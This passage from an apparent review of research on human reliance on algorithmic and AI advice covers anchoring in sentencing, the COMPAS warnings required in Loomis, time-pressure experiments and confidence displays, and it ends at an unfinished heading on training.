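The top row fits anchoring, since the wrong rating affected people's judgment after it had disappeared. But making a judgment first gave little lasting protection. People in that group were right 66% of the time before they saw the wrong rating and 43% of the time afterward. The remaining gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

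Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright. The other wrong answers, given by 46% of the first group and 43% of the second, were "medium", the only other option. Most of the people who answered wrongly had compromised between the witness statements and the AI. A judge who does this may believe she has shown independence, because she didn't adopt the model's answer. Counting only full agreement with the AI would miss this influence.

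In the second experiment, 260 participants rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous witness statements, so the right answer was obvious. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI rated guilt as likely, people who saw the AI's rating first put the probability of guilt at 28, compared with 18 for people who judged first. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI rated it as unlikely, the figures were 71 and 80. Seeing a wrong rating first moved judgments by about ten points even in these easy cases. Seeing a correct rating first made no significant difference.

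Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment by Green and Chen from 2019, in which participants estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the risk score and could revise it afterwards. A court could copy this by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before she opens the risk report. Even if that didn't improve the final sentence, it would show how much she changed the sentence after seeing the score.

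### Anchoring among legal professionals

Experiments on sentencing demands provide evidence that legal professionals are vulnerable to anchoring. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked experienced legal professionals to sentence a defendant after encountering a proposed sentence. In one study the proposal came from an irrelevant source, in another the researchers said they had chosen it at random, and in a third the participants threw dice to produce it. In all three, the sentences moved towards the proposal, and experience did not reduce the effect.

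*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, both lay people and professionals. In studies that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, the anchor shifted decisions by 0.58 standard deviations, or about six months if sentences for a crime have a standard deviation of ten months. Studies without such a control group gave a larger figure, 0.91. Both figures could be too high, because the researchers found some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor affect the size of the shift. Relatively few of the studies concerned criminal cases.

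A prosecutor's demand for 34 months is on the same scale as the sentence, but a COMPAS score of 8 is not, so it can't pull a sentence towards 8 months in any obvious way. The score could anchor the judge's estimate of the risk, which could then affect the sentence, but the dice experiments did not test this. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, found a large effect overall but a weak or non-existent one when people merely happened to see a number before making a judgment. A score that the judge never compares with her own estimate might therefore have little effect as an anchor.

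The word "high" could influence judges more than the number. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a theory of how jurors set damages, in which they first decide whether the amount should be low, medium or high and then choose a figure to match. If judges sentence in a similar way, a high-risk label might encourage them to think of a high sentence before they consider the number of months. This is conjecture, because the theory is about juries awarding money.

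Psychologists also disagree about how an anchor affects thinking. One theory is that people search their memory for facts that fit the anchor. A judge who sees a high score would remember a defendant's missed court date more readily than his new job, and would think worse of him. A rival theory is that the anchor changes only how people use the response scale, so the judge would express the same opinion of the defendant with a higher number. Bystranowski and colleagues say the evidence favours neither theory. Asking the judge why the score could be wrong might help if the first theory is right, but showing her typical sentences for comparable cases would be more useful if the second is.

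### Saved effort and the authority of a number

The experiments give only weak evidence on whether people accept a rating to save effort. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, participants could accept the AI's rating with one click, but had to make another choice to change it. Only 25 of 150 people accepted the wrong rating. But each person had three short cases to read, so accepting it saved very little work. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could hardly have detected an effect of effort, because their participants had to make a prediction before they saw the program's answer.

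Half of the 156 Green and Chen participants who described their strategy said they had used the score as a starting point and adjusted from there. People might do this to save effort, but it could also produce anchoring, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The median participant took 12 minutes for the whole task, or less than 30 seconds per defendant. Even at that speed, only ten of the 156 said they had followed the score completely. Time limits are a better test of whether people rely on the score to save effort, since they change how much a person gains by not checking it.

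Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a risk tool used by prison staff in Catalonia. They cite a report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time. The officials may agree with it to avoid work, or they may have reached the same conclusions themselves.

A number probably doesn't need authority to influence a judge. The legal professionals who threw dice knew that the result had no authority, but it still affected their sentences. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people gave advice much less weight when they thought it came from a statistical method rather than a human. If judges react the same way, a warning from a probation officer could influence them more than the same warning from COMPAS. To test this, researchers would have to give judges identical advice and vary only its supposed source. None of the experiments described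 here did that.

### Unequal blame

Fear of blame should make judges defer more to a high-risk label than to a low-risk one, since only a wrongful release comes to light. Green and Chen found that, overall, the score had about the same influence whether it was above or below what participants would have estimated on their own. But the participants couldn't lose an election or face news coverage over their decisions, so the result is weak evidence about judges.

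Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of blame in a later study with 100 participants in five groups of 20. They paid some people for correct predictions and others for avoiding false positives or false negatives. None of these payments made people more responsive to the program, but paying them to follow its advice did.

Raising the cost of a mistake did not increase deference, but rewarding people for agreeing with the program did. If money stands in for blame, judges might therefore defer when their court expects them to follow the tool or makes them justify every departure from it, regardless of how much they worry about reoffending. This fits Albright's view that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. However, a small bonus is very different from consequences for a judge's career, and groups of 20 are too small to rule out moderate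 effects.

Judges who barely check an algorithm's advice might face no more public criticism than those who check it closely. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions. Participants rated algorithms' decisions as less fair than humans' decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal, although this varied between groups of participants. The experiment did not test how judges themselves behave.

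### Judges who see a risk assessment

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports the most relevant of these experiments, because the participants were 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

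The risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. This held after the researchers controlled for each judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. They had tentatively expected the defendant's class to matter, but not to change the effect of the risk information. Because the result was surprising and comes from one fictional case, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

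Simple deference cannot easily explain the result. If all the judges had moved towards the same risk assessment, they should have treated the two defendants more similarly. Instead, poverty went from reducing the chance of incarceration to increasing it. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the risk information shifted the judges' attention from blame to future crime. A judge who is thinking about blame may see poverty as a reason for leniency, because the defendant had fewer choices, but may see it as a sign of danger when she is thinking about future crime.

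That would be a fifth reason why a high-risk label could lead to a harsher sentence. A judge could weigh the estimate correctly as a prediction and still focus so much on risk that she neglects what the person deserves. Green and Chen raised a similar concern in 2021, in *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*. Testing whether judges' predictions become more accurate would not detect this change.

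It's unclear how far the results for lay people apply to judges. Agudo and colleagues justify using lay participants by citing that 2021 paper as evidence that lay people and professionals behave alike. The dice experiments also found that experience gave no protection, but the meta-analysis of legal anchoring found hints that expertise matters. Judges also have a settled idea of what a case is worth, which lay participants lack. That could make them harder to sway, or just more confident.

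All of these experiments used descriptions of cases, and no decision sent anyone to prison. Their main advantage is that researchers can give people identical cases and change only the advice. Courts with and without a risk tool also differ in their laws, judges and defendants, so a simple comparison between them could not isolate the tool's effect. The experiments can therefore show that a score can change a decision, and in which direction, but they are much less informative about how large the change would be in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a real judge may also respond to things a written summary leaves out, such as remorse, demeanour and her own tiredness. Real consequences might make her check a score more carefully or make her more afraid to depart from it.

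### Recent experiments with language models

Recent work has tested language models, often as possible replacements for judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. Neither study gave judges the models' answers as advice. A model's proposed sentence would be a more direct anchor for a judge than a risk score, because it would be in months.

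Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave working judges an AI system to use in real cases. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those in the second group. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

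Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, with a gain of 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. The rate of appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing did not appear to decline. The assistant mainly helped with legal research and drafting, so these results are weak evidence of how judges treat a prediction of reoffending. Appeal rates also don't show how often judges accepted a wrong answer, because a losing party who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to appeal over it.

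## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on AI advice

A judge who has a few minutes for a hearing might rely more on a risk score than a judge who has an hour. Researchers have tested whether deadlines make pathologists, programmers and people recruited online rely more on AI advice. Several found that they do, but the evidence that deadlines make people accept more wrong advice is weaker. None of the experiments described here put judges under a time limit.

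### Why a deadline could increase reliance

Suppose a judge sees a score that puts a defendant's risk at 60%, but she would estimate 30% if she read the whole file. The score is too high because the model's inputs don't include the drug treatment he has completed.

The simplest explanation is that she checks less. With 20 minutes she would find the treatment report, but with three minutes she never opens it and accepts the 60%. If deadlines work this way, we would expect people in a hurry to accept wrong advice outright more often, especially when checking takes a long time.

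Anchoring would produce smaller shifts. Adjusting away from the first number takes effort, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. After reading the treatment report, the judge might lower her estimate only to 50%, when with more time she would have lowered it to 40%. Wrong advice would then distort her estimate more, even without her fully accepting it. But if she had settled on 30% before seeing the score, her own number would be the anchor, and a deadline should keep her closer to it.

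Relying on advice can also be a sensible way to save effort. If a tool is usually right, someone with too many cases can follow it in most of them and spend the time saved on the hard ones. She will make some mistakes she could have caught, but fewer than if she had rushed through every case alone. If people rely on advice for this reason, a deadline should increase their reliance on an accurate tool and have little effect on their reliance on a poor one.

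A judge under a deadline can rely more on a risk score without over-relying on it, because the deadline also weakens her own evidence. Suppose the score is based on 10 past cases and the full file counts as much as another 10. By the earlier formula, each deserves half the weight. If she has time to absorb only half of the file, her evidence counts as much as 5 cases, and the score's proper share rises to 67%. Giving it that much weight would be a good use of what she knew. The problem would be the short hearing or, if she could have adjourned it, her decision not to.

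### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The most detailed evidence from professionals comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

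A common measure of reliance in such experiments is the weight of advice. It works like Green and Chen's measure of influence, but it follows a single person instead of comparing groups. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5.

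Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If the countdown had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1.7% of such experiments (p = 0.017). The effect was small. For a pathologist who starts at 40% and sees an AI estimate of 60%, the countdown would move the final answer from 49.6% to 50.8%.

Some of the difference may reflect inconsistency in people's estimates rather than reliance on the AI. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so it counts any change between the two rounds as a response to the AI. A pathologist who ignores the AI but happens to say 45% the second time scores 0.25, and if she says 35% she scores 0.17. If people's estimates vary more when they are rushed, the measure rises even if the AI has no more influence on them.

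Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that does take direction into account. It gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This makes a real effect more likely, though they report no test of the difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same research group, gives averages of 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same 560 estimates, so it is not a second confirmation.

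### Did the extra reliance fall on wrong advice?

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. A change was harmful if the pathologist's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the pathologist's final estimate was on the wrong side too. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, so the time limit did not make pathologists abandon correct answers more often.

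In those cases, they were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure worsened automation bias. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors within each group varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

Pathologists seemed to distinguish good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap may have come from pathologists looking more carefully the second time, which would move their estimates towards the truth, and therefore towards the AI's whenever the AI was right. The researchers did not split these figures by time pressure, so we can't tell whether the extra reliance under time pressure was on good advice or bad.

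Overall, the pathologists were more accurate with the AI. Without the AI, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points under it. It's therefore hard to call the extra reliance a mistake, at least on average.

### Puzzles with advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested wrong advice more directly. Their online participants played doctors who had to choose a medicine for sick aliens by applying rules to the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that still worked 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one.

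In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. They could go over the 60 seconds, but the numbers then turned red. Some participants got no AI advice, some saw it with the puzzle, some had to answer before seeing it, and some got a random mix of the three.

| Help from the AI | Followed flawed advice, no clocks | Followed flawed advice, clocks | Average score, no clocks | Average score, clocks |
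|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Advice with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence that a deadline can make people follow bad advice more often (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller for people who had to answer first, as both anchoring and reduced checking would predict. However, advice counted as "flawed" even when it recommended the second-best medicine. A participant in a hurry could confirm that such a medicine worked without looking for a better one, which is a much less serious mistake than accepting a wrong answer.

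Following the AI was also worthwhile. Time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 points per puzzle for people without advice, but by only 0.03 for people who saw advice with the puzzle. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, well above the 0.51 that people scored alone under time pressure. Participants who relied on it more therefore accepted extra errors to save a lot of time, and their average score barely fell.

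An earlier experiment with 159 people found that time pressure did not significantly increase how often they followed flawed advice. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When the advice came with the puzzle, participants followed flawed advice 51% of the time without a clock and 56% with one (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues think the difference was small because participants kept up their hurried habits after the clocks disappeared. If judges do the same, an occasional long hearing might not change how a judge with a permanently crowded schedule uses a risk score.

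Without time pressure, people in the random mix, who saw advice on only some puzzles, followed flawed advice more often than people who saw it on every puzzle. If a court withheld uncertain predictions and showed risk scores only when the model was confident, judges might therefore rely more on the scores they did see. That could be reasonable if those scores were more accurate, but in the experiment, advice was no more accurate when people saw it on only some puzzles.

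People who often followed flawed advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half, with or without time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that, when this group was under time pressure, having them answer before seeing the advice raised their score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an average can hide a few judges who are much more likely than their colleagues to follow flawed advice.

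### Which part of the decision is short of time

Time pressure may affect judges differently while they read the file than after they see the risk score. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied time pressure separately in each phase, using tasks where people answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time before the first answer had no consistent effect, while less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. This is what we would expect if people anchor on their own first answer. Judges who had to record a provisional sentence and were then rushed through the risk report might therefore ignore the report.

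Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only how long participants could look at the evidence. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

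People changed their answer on 17.7% of trials when they had two seconds and on 14.8% when they had ten. Hua and colleagues point out that people's first answers were worse under time pressure, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. The system's advice also improved accuracy most in the two-second condition. The increase in switching could therefore have come entirely from people correcting their own mistakes.

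When the system was wrong, people did worse after seeing its verdict than before. Accuracy on those trials fell by 44% of its initial level with a two-second limit and by 31% with a ten-second limit, but the difference between the two limits was not statistically significant (p = 0.290). The system made only two errors per time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces also found no significant effect of time pressure.

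Participants who said they were guessing switched to the system's answer on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who said they were definitely sure switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. People seem to have followed the system more often when they doubted themselves, whether or not its answer was right. A judge who has barely read the file has good reason to doubt herself, but her doubt doesn't make the risk score more reliable.

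### Experiments that found no increase

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people relied more on an automated aid under high time pressure. The aid was only 85% reliable, and participants were more accurate without it, so ignoring it was sensible. The researchers contrast this with earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure. Those experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have all but forced participants to rely on the aid. Both results fit the idea that people under time pressure rely on an aid when it is reliable enough to help them.

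Evidence on anchoring is mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which time limits made people adjust less from an AI's predictions of students' performance. They also cite a study of consumers' price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes research that used time limits and payments to put pressure on people identifying spam reviews. The effects depended on the combination of conditions.

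### Programmers with one hour or four

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic deadline in *Offloading Score*. They hired 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers recorded each developer's work as a series of steps, and a language model estimated how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those estimated steps that the developer saved by using AI. If a developer took 10 steps and would have needed 15 without AI, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

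The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four hours (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 26% of interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often. But the share of AI-written code in the finished product did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.072).

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Padmakumar and colleagues were testing their measure of reliance, not the effect of deadlines. They assumed that time pressure increases reliance and took the one-hour group's higher score as a sign that the measure worked. If the groups' scores hadn't differed, they would have had reason to doubt the measure. They also didn't test whether developers under time pressure accepted more faulty code.

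### How far the results apply to judges

The pathologists are the closest match to judges because they were experienced professionals doing a task from their own work. Those with more experience relied less on the AI, but the dice experiments found no similar effect of experience among legal professionals. Most other research on reliance provides little evidence about experts. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices.

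A deadline could have a larger effect on judges than on pathologists, because a pathologist with ten seconds can still see the whole image, while a judge with a few minutes may never reach the page that shows why the score is wrong. But a defence lawyer can point the judge to that page, and nobody did this for the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. The same is true of a busy court.

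Following advice to save effort is much harder to justify with a high-risk label than with most of the tools in these experiments. When time is short, it makes sense to follow a facial recognition system that is right 92% of the time. In New York's data, however, nearly half of the people whom COMPAS labelled high risk had no new arrest. A judge who knew this would have little reason to rely on the label instead of reading the file, however busy she was. If a deadline still made a judge defer to the label, the likely causes would be anchoring, a lack of time to check, or a belief that the label is more accurate than it is.

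A direct test would give judges the same file with either 3 or 15 minutes to read it, and show only some of them a risk score that the file gives good reason to doubt. The judges who see no score are essential because time pressure alone could change sentences. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which time pressure amplified implicit racial bias, so a hurried judge who ignores the score may be no fairer than one who follows it.

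## Experiments on uncertainty warnings and training

A judge might treat a risk score more carefully after a warning about its limits or training in how to read it. Wisconsin has required written warnings since 2016, and researchers have tested them on members of the public. In the larger of two experiments, the warnings changed people's estimates of risk but not their decisions. Experiments on training are rarer, and hardly any involved judges.

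### What the court required in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three of its scales. It also stated that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores anyway. When the judge ruled out probation, he cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

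Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. COMPAS also can't be the deciding factor on community supervision, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

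A judge would struggle to separate these uses. If the choice is between probation and prison, finding that a man can't live safely under supervision is almost the same as deciding to imprison him.

The court also required every report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so the court can't see how COMPAS weighs each fact.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
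- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

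Bradley wrote that the warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give the score. But each warning gives a reason for doubt without indicating how much to doubt the score, and none includes an error rate. A judge who learns that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether the high-risk group's rearrest rate there is closer to 30% or 70%. Judges who read the same warnings could therefore discount the score entirely or hardly at all.

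The court's opinion cites New York's research on COMPAS, which found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, but the warnings omit the finding that nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest. Bradley said the court could not evaluate the research's reliability, which may explain the omission. Still, even a figure from another state would have given judges a starting point.

The warning about group data could also lead judges to give the score too little weight, if they misread it to mean that the score is uninformative about an individual. A group's rate can be the best available estimate for one person, as Mossman's story about the pennies showed.

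Two other justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which she took to mean depending on it or placing full confidence in it. This rules out blind acceptance, but a judge who gives the score far too much weight alongside other factors could still claim only to have considered it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She called the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem, since the lawyers could answer few of its questions about how the tool worked. She wrote that the court, which had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, "needed all the help it could get."

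The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, because Loomis had a long record, but a judge's sincere belief that a score made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't. In Englich and colleagues' experiment, legal professionals who threw dice gave different sentences depending on the number, even though they knew it was meaningless.

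### Testing the Wisconsin warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The study used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, and participants decided whether to grant bail. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also didn't make participants better at identifying who had reoffended.

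A warning, like a score, can change someone's estimate without changing their answer to a yes-or-no question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the warnings have little effect on bail decisions, but weaker evidence about sentence length, which judges can adjust by a few months.

To make the warnings more effective, Engel and Grgić-Hlača rewrote them in plain language and, in another version, also told participants how inaccurate machine predictions were. The results were essentially the same, so the main obstacle was probably neither legal jargon nor the missing error rate, at least for this kind of decision.

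The warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction before making any decision of their own. The researchers tested this order because people who decide first may stick to their decision, which leaves a warning little to change. Including more cases in which the defendant had committed a violent crime didn't help either, whether the program predicted crime in general or violent crime in particular.

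When the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the program's advice less often, but the drop came when the advice was closer to the truth. Feedback and payment without the graphics had only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. A warning that makes people sceptical can therefore make their decisions worse. A court that measured success by how often judges departed from the score would have counted this as an improvement.

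In a smaller online experiment, three groups of 75 people read descriptions of 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would reoffend. One group saw no score, another saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with the court's warning about minority offenders. Their predictions were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, respectively. None of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning.

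This test was limited because it included only one of the five warnings and because the scores had not changed people's accuracy much to begin with. The scores did influence people's ratings in a follow-up experiment, in which the same researchers raised or lowered the COMPAS scores by up to three points and asked participants to rate the defendants on the same scale. People who saw the raised scores gave an average rating of 5.96, compared with 3.88 for people who saw the lowered ones. Nobody in the follow-up saw a warning, so it didn't test whether one would have weakened this effect.

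In both experiments, the warnings were the same for every defendant, so they could not help anyone tell which scores were reliable.

### Showing how uncertain each prediction is

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested four ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty about individual cases in a skin cancer screening task. The 50 participants had an average age of 26 and no medical training in skin cancer. They first memorised five warning signs of the disease, then classified 15 images as benign or cancerous. After each answer, they saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. They received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

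The AI was right about 12 of the 15 images (80%), but its average confidence was 88%. A statistical correction lowered this average to 80%, and Cao and colleagues call the corrected figures calibrated. They showed some participants no confidence figure, some the original figure, and some the calibrated one. The rest saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, such as "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", followed by how many of those 72 would actually be benign.

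The AI gave wrong advice 86 times to someone who had answered correctly. This table shows how often these people switched to the wrong answer, and whether people in general switched more often when the AI was more confident:

| What participants saw | Switched to the wrong answer | Switched more often when the AI was more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 8 of 18 (44%) | No |
| Original confidence | 12 of 24 (50%) | No |
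| Calibrated confidence | 14 of 23 (61%) | No |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes |

Only the frequency display led people to rely on the AI more when it was confident and less when it wasn't. When the AI agreed with someone who was wrong, people who saw no confidence figure became 13.3 points more confident in their mistake, on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw the frequency became 2.5 points less confident. A similar display could restrain a judge who already favours prison and then sees a high-risk label. Participants didn't notice the display's benefit, since those who saw it rated their own understanding no higher than those who saw percentages.

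But people still switched to wrong answers about as often with the frequency display as with the others. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, but a simpler explanation is that someone who used the confidence figure sensibly would have had good reason to accept most of the wrong advice. The AI was wrong about three images, and its original confidence in those predictions was 94%, 82% and 64%. Most participants classified the first two images correctly on their own, while only 12% did so for the third, so 80 of the 86 cases of wrong advice involved predictions in which the AI was at least 82% confident.

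A yellow flag would have had the same problem. With an entropy threshold of 0.9, it would have appeared on the 64% prediction but not on the other two, so it would have warned people in only 6 of the 86 cases. A judge needs other evidence to catch a prediction that is confident and wrong, and must be willing to act on that evidence, because neither a flag nor a well-designed percentage can reveal the error.

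Participants didn't distinguish well between good and bad advice. In Cao and colleagues' counts, participants who disagreed with the AI switched about 53% of the time, both when it was right (154 of 289 cases) and when it was wrong (46 of 86).

The wording of the frequency display may also have affected the results. If an AI is 72% confident that each of 100 images is benign, it will classify all 100 as benign, and about 72 of them will be. According to the display, however, the AI would classify only 72 as benign, and 51 of those would be. Calculated the same way, the second number would be about 36 at 60% confidence and about 81 at 90%. This exaggerates the gap between uncertain and confident predictions, so people may have been responding to that exaggeration as well as to the frequency format.

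A court could use a simpler version, such as "Of every 100 people with this score, about 55 were arrested again and 45 were not" for the highest PSA score. The court would still have to add the number of past cases, because a rate per 100 doesn't show how much data it is based on.

Participants were also more likely to switch from "benign" to "cancer" after advice than from "cancer" to "benign". They had initially called 59% of the images cancerous, though only 20% were. If judges fear missing a dangerous offender as much as these participants feared missing a cancer, a wrong high-risk label could sway them more than a wrong low-risk one.

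Other research on confidence figures has had mixed results. Cao and colleagues describe one study in which people relied on an AI about as much when its stated confidence was below 30% as when it was above 70%. In another, showing confidence as frequencies helped people trust the right predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. In a third, people made better decisions when the researchers overstated the AI's confidence to offset the way people respond to such figures. A court could hardly do the same, because it would have to give judges probabilities it knew were false.

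Poorly chosen displays of uncertainty can also make people rely on a tool too little. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a cancer model with error bars so wide that many healthy patients appear to be possible early cases, which might lead doctors to override it every time. They also describe a method called CLUE, which identifies the facts about a case that make a model's prediction uncertain. If a judge learned that a prediction was uncertain because of a man's unusual criminal record, the judge would know to read that record closely.

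### Why knowing statistics may not be enough

Cao and colleagues found that people who said they were more familiar with probability and statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 2.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.23). For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point would raise it to 69%.

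Switching to the AI's answer might have been good judgment. The AI was right in 77% of the cases where participants disagreed with it, so someone who understood the figures should have switched often. The analysis combined switches to right and wrong answers, so it's unclear whether these people were also better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They may simply have trusted numbers more. The finding is also exploratory and relies on 50 people's ratings of their own knowledge.

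Training that makes judges switch to the tool's prediction more often, whether the tool is right or wrong, reduces mistakes only if the tool is right in most disagreements. Suppose a course raises judges' rate of switching from 50% to 69%. In 100 disagreements, they would switch 19 more times. If the tool is right in 77 of the 100, about 15 of the extra switches correct a mistake and 4 introduce one. If it is right in only 40, about 8 correct a mistake and 11 introduce one.

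Teaching people how accurate a tool is may also backfire. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which any statement about an AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. People may take a precise figure as a sign of quality. This might partly explain why the accuracy information in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment did not make participants more sceptical.

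### What training could teach

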